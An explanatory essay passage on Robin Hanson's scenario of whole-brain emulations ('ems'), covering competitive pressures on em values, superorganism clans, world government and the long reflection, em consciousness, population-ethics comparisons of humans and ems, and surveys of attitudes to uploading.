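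This is a good argument about people, but copying weakens it. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Alexander's review quotes, Hanson says that tired people lose about 0.1% of their performance per minute and recover about 1% per minute of rest. Someone who works for an hour therefore loses about 6% and needs six minutes to recover. An employer who started each task with a copy of a rested em could skip those six minutes.

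Competition could also make mind-wandering rare. A company benefits when a worker whose mind wanders notices a hidden problem, but it could run a few emulations who think freely and thousands who concentrate. Friendship and office politics would also matter less among copies that run for only an hour.

A reader commenting on Hanson's post argued that a modified em needs only a small advantage over its rivals to take over an industry. If researchers find a change that lets an em do the same work with 10% less processing, employers will switch to it, and the researchers could charge a licence fee of 5% of its wages, so many people would look for such changes. Even if Hanson is right that most changes to a mind make it worse, a few profitable ones could still spread everywhere.

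Hanson says his reply covers only the early em era and offers no long-term assurances. For that period, he has the better case about jobs that need judgement, where nobody yet knows how to improve on a whole human mind. His reply gives much less reason for confidence once engineers have had time to experiment.

### Ems that sacrifice themselves for their clan

Competition might also change what an em thinks of as itself. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that ems would form superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related ems who are each ready to die for the group's shared aims. Ants and bees similarly die for their colonies.

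Such a group would have large economic advantages. Its members would be willing to work only while at peak alertness and then be deleted, which Shulman thinks might multiply productivity several times. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performers and delete the rest. Because its members would share the same goals, it could trust them not to sell pirated copies of themselves. If every copy agreed to be deleted after a short time, none would live long enough for its loyalties to change.

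Some people already hold views that would make them suitable. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying the person dies. Others might believe that deletion is death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even a selfish em would have a reason to encourage loyalty among its future copies, because if it cared equally about them, it would want them to care about each other.

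Superorganisms would be dangerous opponents. Suppose one country could destroy another with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could restore its dead from backups after rebuilding the hardware, so it might consider the attack worthwhile.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answers that most of these gains do not require such devotion. Ems could agree before copying that a copy's life will end when its money runs out, and they could use contracts, property and trade to get the other gains. Shared values also have drawbacks. Copies doing different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge that knowledge into one mind, so a group that kept returning to the same saved file would innovate slowly. Hanson also observes that winning organisms and organisations tend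 to enforce loyalty on a small scale, such as within a body or a team, much more than across a species or a nation.

Hanson argues persuasively that a single superorganism is unlikely to take over the world. But much of Shulman's picture could still be right, because an em who signs a contract to end after an hour's work has also accepted its own deletion. Hanson and Shulman disagree about whether ems would accept deletion out of loyalty or as part of a deal.

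### Competing first and enjoying life later

In all these scenarios, an interest in anything besides growth is a handicap. Assadi describes an important objection that originated with Carl Shulman in 2012 and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed the following year. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to gather resources now as someone who only wants to spread. They can compete as hard as anyone and use their resources to promote happiness once the competition is over.

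Shulman imagines two civilisations sending self-copying probes to distant galaxies. One cares only about expanding, and the other wants to end up with good lives. Every probe needs fuel, shielding, factory equipment and huge stores of data, so adding an instruction to create happy lives later might slow it by only one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, the second civilisation's probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, the race would end while the gap was still tiny, whereas in unlimited space the gap would eventually decide the winner.

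Christiano adds that selection favours patience, which is compatible with caring about others. People who care today about what happens in a thousand years will tend to have the most influence then. We have not seen much of this effect because animals cannot plan that far ahead and humans cannot pass on their values intact. Ems could do both, so the exact copying that lets harsh values spread would also let humane values spread.

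But patient people do not all want good things. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, adds fanatics to the argument using the replicator equation, a standard tool for studying how strategies spread in a population:

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (*f* − average *f*)

Here *x* is a group's share of the population and *f* is the rate at which it spreads. A group's share grows whenever it spreads faster than average. In Crawford's example, patient altruists start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics, who are equally patient, start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8. Everyone else spreads at 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20%, then falls as the fanatics take over. By the fifteenth time step, the fanatics make up nearly 95% of the population and the altruists about 5%.

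Crawford chose these rates for illustration and admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster forever. Altruists may also reason better and cooperate more easily. But fanatics often do well in times of fear and are more willing to seize power by force. Crawford concludes that nobody should be confident either way.

The argument also works less well for ems than for probes. A probe can carry its purpose as unused data, while an em's values are part of the mind that does the work. An em who spent five hundred years suppressing its interest in friendship would probably have lost it by the end. A clan could save a copy of its founder from before the race and promise to hand over power to it later, but the clan's working members would then have to keep a promise to someone they no longer resembled.

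The race also has to end. If clans always needed their full strength to defend what they had, they could never spend it on anything else. And in Hanson's scenario, trillions of ems live during the race, and they would not benefit from happy lives in distant galaxies.

### Three things that could stop the race

Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explains that this can happen even if no one has bad goals and AI does not seize power. Such a future is not bad by definition, and he leaves open how good or bad it would be.

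Assadi sees three things that could prevent competition from removing what people value. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that win wars or markets but that nobody wants. Political units have tended to get larger through history, though no state has ever ruled the whole world. Very uneven growth might make conquest possible. By Assadi's figures, industrialisation took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar jump could take a country from 15% to as much as 95%. A country that developed ems a few months before its rivals might gain a similar advantage.

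Strong coordination between independent powers could also work. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by dividing the sea into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. Countries similarly cooperated to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Stopping competition between ems would be much harder, since cheating would be more profitable and easier to hide. Better lie detectors might help, and so might robots that rival powers build together to enforce treaties, but each side would need to trust the robots' code. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for inspecting nuclear weapons that looked innocent but secretly let a country cheat.

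Finally, defence might become so much easier than attack that people could ignore their competitors. Foragers on the remote Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach. A community of leisure-loving ems on Earth would have similar protection only if technology came to strongly favour defenders.

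Assadi combines these into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier protections are missing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of no world government. If there is none, they put the chance of no strong coordination at 70%, and if both are missing, the chance of no strong defensive advantage at 80%. Multiplying these gives about 34%, so they should think there is at least about a 34% chance that humanity will not choose its future.

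The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three protections are missing. Someone who accepted the argument about patient altruists could reject that assumption. If they thought competition had only a 50% chance of leading to an unwanted future, the estimate would fall from 34% to about 17%. The true probability could also be higher than 34%, because a world government might exist and fail to control competition. The formula also leaves out extinction and AI takeover. If there is a 20% chance that one of those happens first, 34% falls to about 27%.

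Assadi argues that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future could dismiss the possibility. Assigning it a probability close to zero does require such confidence, but three moderate judgements can make the probability fairly small. A person who gave each of the three protections a 63% chance of arriving if the earlier ones had failed would get a minimum of only 5%. None of the formula's inputs comes from data, so it is most useful for showing where people disagree.

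### Changing what pays

Bostrom considers two ways to protect minds that still enjoy life. One is to prevent purely competitive minds from arising. Checking each copy against its original would easily stop copying errors, but minds also change as they learn, and some people alive today would already give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. To keep everyone the same, society would have to ban experiments and change, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

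Bostrom prefers to change the economic incentives. A government could tax ems who outsource their minds and subsidise those who keep a full range of human abilities. Harmless machines without feelings could go on working, and might make everyone else richer. Bostrom does not expect markets to do this without intervention. Powerful competitors might steal from the ems who keep their human abilities, or get laws changed in their own favour. The values of those more human ems might also drift. And if a million people want happy minds to exist in the distant future, each can leave the others to pay for them.

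A single country could not keep such a policy for long. If protecting leisure reduced its growth rate by a tenth, it would fall behind like the clan that spent money on music. Its leaders might abandon the policy as soon as they saw this coming. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton could be a world government, an alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself, and it would not have to run people's lives.

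Ems could make a singleton easier to build. Shulman describes police forces staffed by copies of one trusted em, regularly restarted from the same file so that their loyalties don't drift. There could be one officer for every resident. Rival powers could also use joint teams to inspect each other's territory, then wipe the inspectors' memories so that neither side learns military secrets. The same methods could enforce a limit on copying, protect a democracy or keep a dictator in power permanently.

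### World government and the long reflection

Assadi takes the danger of dictatorship seriously. He quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world government might last much longer than earlier tyrannies, because it would have no foreign rivals to fall behind and its people would have no example of a better way to live. He also cites Hanson's warning that a world government might "rot". Companies, legal systems and large software systems all seem to get worse with age, and competition normally replaces them, but a world government that stopped working well would have no competitors to replace it.

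The best answer to the second worry is that a singleton could keep competition within limits it sets. Firms already compete for customers, and politicians for votes, under rules that someone chose. Assadi considers such deliberate competition compatible with humanity choosing its future. But the singleton itself would still have no competitors, and Hanson expects the decay to occur at that top level. The worry about permanent tyranny has no comparable answer. Bostrom admits that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and Assadi suggests that coordination between independent powers may be safer to promote.

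The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a different use for global control, which they call a long reflection. Once humanity was safe from extinction, it would avoid irreversible steps, perhaps for centuries, while people worked out what kind of future would be best. Unrestricted copying of ems would presumably have to wait until the reflection ended.

Hanson criticized this idea in 2021. He argued that irreversible change is normal, because millions of small choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to undo. Preventing all such change would take a much stronger government than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People who lived under it for centuries would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required wide agreement, a small group could keep it going forever.

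Defenders can reply that a reflection could be limited to a few choices, such as whether to allow unlimited copying or who may claim other star systems, and could have a fixed end date. Competition can also close off options permanently, and more quickly, so refusing to coordinate is not a way to keep them open. These replies weaken Hanson's objection, but even a ban that covered only copying would need worldwide inspection of computers.

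The proposal also makes sense only if reflection would improve people's choices. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* offers a supporting analogy. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. Similarly, even if very few futures are excellent, people might reach one if enough of them aim for it. But people have no agreed test for a good future, as engineers had for flight.

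Hanson and Alexander disagree about whether unfamiliar values are a loss. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, Hanson compares people who reject the em world to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values. Our ancestors would have hated much about modern life. Alexander accepts that his values are arbitrary and local but says he would defend them anyway. He distrusts people who approve in advance of whatever values their descendants adopt, which would mean approving of cruel ones too.

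Anyone who wants a period of reflection would have to arrange it before free copying began, because Hanson's em era would last only about as long as many public inquiries. Fast ems would experience centuries in that time and could use them to think, but competition would already have changed which minds were there to do so.

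## How different moral theories rate the scenario

Under nearly every moral theory, how desirable this future would be depends on whether ems would be conscious, meaning that it would feel like something to be one. If they wouldn't be, trillions of ems could joke, complain and beg for mercy without any of them being better or worse off.

### Whether ems would feel anything

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so a computer organised like a brain would be conscious. Biological theorists think it depends on the living material itself.

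In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) supports functionalism by imagining a gradual replacement. A tiny machine replaces one neuron in someone's brain with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The rest of the brain receives the same signals, so the person behaves as before. The machine repeats this until the whole brain is electronic. If the person is no longer conscious at the end, their consciousness must have vanished at a single step or faded over many. A sudden loss would mean that one neuron made the difference between full consciousness and none. Fading would mean that, partway through, someone might see only in black and white while sincerely praising the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would survive the replacement.

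This assumes that a chip can compute everything a neuron does, and that a person who reasons perfectly well could not be so wrong about their own experience. The person's reports can't settle whether they are wrong, because the chips would produce the same words either way. Chalmers notes that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, while a simulated computer really computes. He thinks consciousness is like computing. Hauskeller (2012) argues that we have little reason to expect a functional copy of a brain to have similar experiences, or any at all.

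In *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum (2022) describes an experiment that biological theorists use as evidence. People briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. Asked for all of them, they can name only three or four. But if a signal after the letters vanish indicates which row to report, they can name three or four from that row, whichever it is. They seem to have seen all twelve letters but can report only a few. The philosopher Ned Block concludes that one leading functionalist theory is wrong to treat experience as simply information available for speech and reasoning. Even if Block is right, his conclusion counts against that theory more than against emulation, because an accurate model of the visual system would copy whatever process held on to the other letters.

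Mandelbaum also objects that a wiring diagram leaves out the brain's chemistry. In the roundworm, chemicals can change how every neuron and synapse works. In people, a drug can cause sleep or hallucinations, probably without altering any connections. A copy of the wiring alone might therefore have no moods or motivation. Mandelbaum thinks such ems could be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control. If the details that matter include individual molecules, copying a brain may never be practical.

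Mandelbaum's argument is a strong objection to copying only the brain's wiring, but Schons already lists hormones and other chemical signals among the requirements for a real emulation. Nobody would hire an em with no motivation, either. The argument is therefore mainly a reason to expect that ems will arrive late or never. It gives less reason to expect an economy full of ems that behave like people but feel nothing, because that outcome would require the biological theory to be true.

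Some philosophers think consciousness also needs a body and surroundings. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that they may be right but replies that engineers could simulate those too, as Hanson expects they would. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses an objection that is harder to answer, that consciousness needs analogue (continuously varying) processes, which a digital computer can only imitate.

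If ems feel nothing, the scenario's value depends almost entirely on how biological humans fare. Caplan, who doubts that ems would be conscious, writes on Econlib that biological humans "will enjoy immense prosperity". That would make the scenario very good, as long as people without assets got a share. Stealing copies of ems and deleting spurs would harm nobody. But a dying person who chose emulation would gain nothing from it, and a world where ems had replaced all humans would contain no happiness.

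Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness. On those accounts, an em with plans and preferences might matter morally even if it felt nothing.

### Ten billion humans or ten trillion ems

Suppose that ems are conscious and that there are two possible futures. In one, 10 billion biological humans each have a lifetime welfare of 50. In the other, 10 trillion ems each have a lifetime welfare of 1. Any life above zero is worth living, so the ems' lives are barely worth living. These numbers are invented, and the ems' actual welfare might be much higher, or below zero.

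*Population Ethics*, an online guide, describes the main ways to rank populations of different sizes. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, while the average view divides that sum by the number of people. A critical-level view counts each person's welfare only from some threshold *c* upwards, and people below the threshold make the outcome worse:

value = number of people × (welfare − *c*)

| View | 10 billion humans | 10 trillion ems | Prefers |
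|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 billion | 10 trillion | ems |
| Average | 50 | 1 | humans |
| Critical level of 0.9 | 491 billion | 1 trillion | ems |
| Critical level of 1 | 490 billion | 0 | humans |
| Critical level of 2 | 480 billion | −10 trillion | humans |

On the total view, the em future is 20 times better. To find where a critical-level view changes sides, we can set the two values equal:

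10 billion × (50 − *c*) = 10 trillion × (1 − *c*)

This gives *c* = 950/999, or about 0.95. The switch comes so close to the ems' own welfare because there are a thousand ems for every human, so their combined value decides the result unless the threshold cancels nearly all the value of each em's life.

Variable-value theories behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. For example, a theory might count any population, however large, as at most 100 billion people. The ems would then score at most 100 billion, and the humans nearly 500 billion.

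The total view's case for ems is also sensitive to small changes in their welfare. If their welfare were −1 instead of 1, their future would be worth −10 trillion, making it a catastrophe instead of a great success. Nobody can reliably measure a difference of two points on a scale where a good human life scores 50. Doubts about consciousness make less difference. If ems' welfare is 1, the expected total favours them as long as they have more than a 5% chance of being conscious.

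### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984.

The Repugnant Conclusion is difficult to reject because a series of reasonable-looking steps leads to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains these steps with imaginary populations. The first has 10 billion people with a welfare of 50. Adding another 10 billion at 20 doesn't seem worse, since nobody is worse off and the new people's lives are worth living. Giving everyone a welfare of 36 then seems better, because it raises the average from 35 and makes everyone equal. The result is twice as many people, each worse off than the original 10 billion were.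 Repeating these steps leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living.

In Hanson's scenario, markets would produce something similar. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, Fitch quotes him describing ems who "can barely afford to exist". But an em could be very poor and still enjoy life. If ems on subsistence pay had a welfare of 20, few people would find their world repugnant, and a critical-level view would rank it higher at any threshold below about 20.

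Biological humans would still exist, at least at first. If they lost nothing, creating ems would resemble the first of the steps above, which adds people without harming anyone. It would still be bad on the average view, because 10 trillion ems at 1 would lower the average from 50 to 1.05. Adding a billion people in torment, at −50, would lower it only to about 41, so the average view ranks adding them above adding the ems.

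A critical-level view with a threshold of 2 has the same problem, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit thought the name unfair but wrote of the view, "I cannot see how this view could be true." In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 co-authors argue that implying the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't necessarily make a theory inadequate. The em world's resemblance to that conclusion is therefore a reason to doubt that such a world is desirable, but it doesn't prove that it is undesirable.

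### Existing people and the worst off

Some people think we have no duty to create happy people. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, the 10 trillion possible ems are no reason to bring about the em world, which should be judged by how it would affect people alive now. It would be good for those who owned shares and terrible for those who lost their wages and got no help.

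A strict version of this view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which few people accept. A milder version gives extra weight to existing people. In the numerical example, that weight would have to be more than 20 to make the humans' future better.

Other philosophers think that creating good lives adds no value but creating bad lives is wrong. Suppose the ems' average of 1 includes 100 billion ems at −10. Their suffering totals −1 trillion, and on this view the happy ems do not offset it. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a version that requires only that the future's total welfare stay above zero, which this population of ems would satisfy.

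Under these views, someone who saw no reason to create an em would still have to care about its welfare once it existed, as they would about anyone else's. This applies even if they had opposed the em world in advance.

Giving priority to the worst off can strengthen the preference for the ems. Prioritarians count a gain for more if the person who gets it is badly off. If they do this by adding up the square roots of people's welfare, each human counts for about 7 instead of 50, while each em still counts for 1. The preference for the ems then rises from 20:1 to about 141:1. By contrast, someone who judged each future only by its worst-off member would prefer the humans, and the suffering of a single tortured em could be enough to decide the comparison.

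If rich humans and poor ems lived side by side, prioritarians would have strong reason to transfer wealth to the ems. Prioritarians would therefore find it hard to defend Hanson's picture of biological humans as comfortable retirees.

### Love, art, autonomy and variety

On objective-list theories, things such as love, knowledge, achievement and freedom make a life better even if they don't make it more pleasant. The em world would have some of these. Its workers would be extremely accomplished, and Hanson expects most to marry and thinks an em could check that a marriage would last by looking at older copies of itself. But an em working twelve hours a day would have little time for art, and one that could not leave its job or refuse to be copied would have little autonomy.

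Running as software doesn't prevent a mind from having any of the goods on an objective list. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have more and deeper friendships than humans, and could carry out more elaborate projects without losing interest. An objective-list theorist could therefore welcome emulation while objecting to the competition in Hanson's scenario.

Even a life with little love or art might have some value, and 10 trillion such lives could together have a lot. To avoid this conclusion, someone could hold that no number of such lives is worth one excellent life. Taken strictly, that view would make it wrong to risk a single excellent life, even slightly, to give trillions of people good but ordinary lives.

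Lack of variety is a particular problem for ems because Hanson expects most of them to be copies of the few hundred most productive people. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) criticises the total view and many of its rivals for recommending a "monoculture". The way to get the most welfare from a fixed amount of resources is to find the few beings that turn resources into welfare most efficiently and copy them everywhere.

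In *The Saturation View*, William MacAskill suggests that near-duplicates add less and less value, up to a limit. Suppose the 10 trillion ems belonged to a thousand clans of 10 billion members each. If each clan could count for at most a million people, all the ems together would count for 1 billion people, compared with 500 billion for the humans. This assumes, in the humans' favor, that none of them are alike. For the ems to count for as much as the humans, the limit would have to be at least 500 million people per clan.

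This fits many people's sense that a world of copies would be missing something. But it also makes the value of a new life depend on whether someone similar lived long ago or lives in a distant galaxy, which seems irrelevant to the person living it.

### Whether copies count separately

Kent (2019) isolates the question with a thought experiment in *Replication Ethics*. Alice, Bob and some others are 21 and dying, but there is just enough time to scan their brains. Engineers can either emulate the rest of Alice's life a million times or emulate a million different people once each. Each emulation runs in isolation with the same simulated world and random events, so all the copies of Alice live identical lives. None of them knows about the others.

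If every life counts separately, the engineers should run many copies of Alice rather than scan a million different people, because one scan is cheaper. On the opposite view, which Kent calls replication futility, copies after the first add no value. On a milder view, replication inferiority, they add some value, but less than new people would. Kent thinks it makes no difference whether the copies run at the same time or one after another.

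One argument for futility is that it's hard to say what counts as one copy. Engineers could split every wire in Alice's computer lengthwise and describe the result as two computers doing the same calculations, but it would be strange if this doubled the number of people. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* argues against futility for physically separate computers, comparing them to two similar brains, which are not one person.

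Replication futility is harder to accept when the repeated life is bad. It seems to imply that torturing a million identical Alices is no worse than torturing one. Someone could discount repeated happiness without discounting repeated pain, but they would need a reason to treat the two differently.

Kent also considers copies that are almost identical. If a second Alice adds no value, then a second Alice who once sees a slightly different shade of red can't add much. A theory that discounts exact copies must therefore discount near copies too, which requires a measure of how alike two lives are. Kent warns that people could misuse such a measure to treat groups they disliked as interchangeable. He suggests treating any two people alive today as completely different for practical purposes.

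Few of Hanson's ems would be exact copies in this sense. If one copy of John spent three hundred years as a lawyer and another spent them as an engineer, they would have very different lives. Spurs come much closer. In a talk, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for twenty years. In fact, a thousand copies of the plumber each do a two-hour job every day, and only one carries on to the next day. Those thousand jobs might differ no more than one person's ordinary days at work. We don't usually think a repetitive day is worthless because it resembles the day before, so even the spurs' hours should probably count for something.

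### Whether ending a spur is a death

Deleting a spur is a death only if the spur does not survive as the em that carries on, which depends on what makes someone the same person over time. According to biological theories, a person survives only if their living brain or body does, so the person whose brain is scanned dies and no em is that person. Under these theories, it is unclear what would make two ems the same person. Psychological theories require the right continuity of memory and character, which an em could have. According to closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whoever is most closely connected to them afterwards.

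Chalmers gives an argument on each side of whether people could survive uploading. Suppose engineers scan Dave without harming him and start an emulation. Dave would still be in his own body, so the emulation would seem to be somebody new, and destroying Dave's brain wouldn't seem to turn it into Dave. Suppose instead that they replace 1% of Dave's brain with electronics each month for a hundred months. No single step seems to kill him, so the electronic person at the end seems to be Dave. If speeding up the process makes no difference, an instant replacement should preserve him too. Chalmers leans towards thinking people could survive uploading, but would hesitate to try it if it destroyed the brain all at once.

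Parfit thought that if someone split into two people, neither would be identical to the original, but each would have what matters in survival. On that view, an em has no reason to dread making a spur. The spur might still dread its own end, because nobody else will remember what it experienced after it was copied.

Hanson expects that ems will not see a spur's end as a death. He compares the spur to a partygoer who has taken a drug that will stop them remembering the party. Most people in that situation would not think they were about to die. But he predicts this attitude because competition would favour it, "not because it's philosophically correct".

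The person who wakes up after the party is the one who was there, with the same brain, even if the memories are gone. But the em that carries on shares only a source file with the spur and has no connection to anything the spur did. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) notes that some supporters of emulation think each branch immediately becomes a separate person, whose end would be a death.

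Asking the ems wouldn't help. One survey respondent observed that a faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about emulation would also be enthusiastic, while a copy of a sceptic would be unhappy.

If what matters in survival comes in degrees, ending a spur after an hour is closer to forgetting an afternoon than to dying, because almost everything about it survives in the other copies. A spur that had run for ten years and fallen in love would lose much more by being ended. Employers could reduce the moral risk by storing a spur's final state instead of deleting it, so that someone could restart it later.

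The number of deaths also matters. Per year of life, two-hour spurs like Hanson's plumbers would die about 350,000 times as often as people who live to 80. Shulman and Bostrom describe such minds as mature, very young and capable of living a long time, so if death is bad because it takes away future life, each deletion could be a great loss. If death is bad in itself, the enormous number of deaths would count against the em economy.

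Whether spurs count as separate people changes the numerical comparison. Suppose an em and its spurs have 1,000 units of welfare between them. On the total view, their value is 1,000 either way. On a critical-level view with a critical level of 0.95, it is about 999 if they count as one person but only 50 if they count as a thousand people with 1 unit each.

### Minds that get more from the same resources

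The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that utilitarianism seems to require us to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could really be like this, and call such minds super-beneficiaries.

Compared with humans, ems could multiply quickly, think faster and live on less. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, that energy would support 120 times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom would measure a fast em's life in the years it experiences, not calendar years.

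Minds designed from scratch could go further. Evolution probably made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end all chance of having children, while no single meal affects those chances as much. Designers could correct this imbalance and remove the boredom that makes pleasures fade. If welfare means getting what you want, they could even build minds that are fully satisfied because they want only for at least fourteen stars to exist, though this may be a better reason to doubt that theory of welfare than to build such minds.

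Human-sized minds may not be the most efficient either. Vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, and a few gigantic minds would if it grows faster. On the total view, ems are therefore better than humans in the numerical example, but a consistent total utilitarian would replace ems as soon as happier minds, or minds that needed fewer resources, became available.

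Ignoring the interests of digital minds is hard to justify. Shulman and Bostrom defend the principle that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Most excuses for treating ems as lesser beings would sound like old defences of racism. But simple utilitarianism goes to the other extreme. Once super-beneficiaries existed (beings that gain far more well-being than humans from the same resources), it would require us to give them everything and let humanity die out if humans were no longer useful.

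Under many moral theories, giving away everything you own goes beyond duty. Rights-based theories often also forbid taking other people's property to give away. Even so, if ems could copy themselves freely, equal rights to votes and public benefits would soon give them control of both.

Shulman and Bostrom propose asking what rules we would accept for humans who had the same powers as ems. If people could make unlimited copies of themselves, we would probably require each person to share one vote with their copies. A similar rule for ems would not necessarily be prejudiced. Society already protects minorities whose needs are expensive to meet, which might justify reserving something for humans.

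"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more well-being from resources than humans do, and 0.01% to humans. To a total utilitarian, this is almost exactly as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It could also be over 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because total wealth would be so large. Once world output had doubled a little more than thirteen times, 0.01% of it would equal all of today's output.

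This is a good bargain if people make it in advance and everyone keeps it. But humans would later depend on minds that outnumbered them and could take back the last 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the agreement, but shaping someone's values to secure their consent is troubling in itself. Ems would already have human values, so engineers would have to select for this commitment by choosing whom to copy.

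### What remains a matter of judgement

Once someone chooses a moral theory and supplies the numbers, they can often calculate the verdict. But they can't get the numbers from the theory, because population ethics doesn't determine whether an em's life scores 1 or −1, or whether the em feels anything.

People who are unsure which theory is right could weigh each by how likely it is to be true. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the total view and a 90% chance to a view that counts only the 10 billion humans. If both theories measure value in the same units, the total view contributes 950 billion in favour of the ems and the other view contributes 450 billion in favour of the humans, so the ems win even though this person thinks the total view is probably false. If each theory instead gets votes in proportion to its probability, the humans win by nine to one. Shulman and Bostrom favour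 setting aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if spending everything on super-beneficiaries would probably be better.

People with very different moral theories can support some of the same policies. Preventing lives of extreme suffering is important on the total view, and also if all that matters is avoiding bad lives. Supporting humans who lose their wages would take a very small share of a fast-growing economy's output, and it would matter enormously to anyone who gives priority to existing people.

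Effects on the distant future could outweigh all of these considerations. In *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson notes that for people who care mainly about the very long run, the em era matters mostly for its influence on later eras.

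## What surveys of experts and the public show

Few people judge the future by working through a moral theory. In *Choices*, Hanson offers the simpler option of judging the em era by the standards people already use when talking about the distant future. He takes those standards from a psychology study about the year 2050.

### What people care about in 2050

*Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies with 595 people in total. Participants in each study imagined society in 2050 after one big change. In the first three studies, the change was success against climate change, looser abortion laws or legal marijuana. In the other five, a religious group had become more powerful. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in areas such as crime and technology, and in people's character and values. The researchers then tested which of these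 expectations were associated with support for the change now, such as willingness to vote for a Muslim politician.

Only expectations about how warm and moral people would be were consistently linked to support in their own right. Hanson's blog post *What About The Future Matters?* quotes more of the results. People were somewhat more likely to support a change if they thought it would reduce crime, poverty and disease, but that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for warmth and morality. Expected progress in science and education mattered in only one study, and expectations about wealth, pleasure and freedom made almost no difference.

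Hanson concludes that most people care mainly about whether future people will be honest, caring and friendly. The em world could do well by that standard, because Hanson expects ems to keep human feelings, work in close teams and mostly marry, and he thinks agreeable people do better at work. Ems' subsistence pay and twelve-hour days would hardly matter by the same standard.

But nobody asked the participants about ems, or even directly which futures were good. Someone who expects people to become kinder probably also expects less crime, so the apparent effect of expected kindness on support for a policy may partly reflect expected drops in crime. Few people would expect legal marijuana to push wages down to subsistence, and if nobody expects a change to affect wages much, the study can't measure how much they care about wages. People may also assume a policy will make everyone nicer because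 they already like it.

Hanson was unhappy with the study's statistics and called the result "pretty sad", because future people will care about much more than whether they are nice. He suspects that people talk about the distant future partly to show their friends that they support good behaviour. If so, their answers may not show what they would want if they had to live in it. If the participants were told that ems delete copies of themselves every evening, they might decide that ems were neither warm nor moral.

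### Who approves of uploading

The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues asked 1,007 online participants about emulation itself in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall et al., 2023). The researchers gave them a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his brain cells one by one and copy his brain onto a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants rated how much they approved of what he did on a scale from 1 to 7.

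The participants' average score was about 4.2, close to the midpoint. People who did not believe in an afterlife averaged 4.6, those who were unsure 4.2, and believers 3.9. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved a little less, but this explained only about 4% of the variation. About two-thirds of the participants were atheists or agnostics, so a more religious population would probably approve less.

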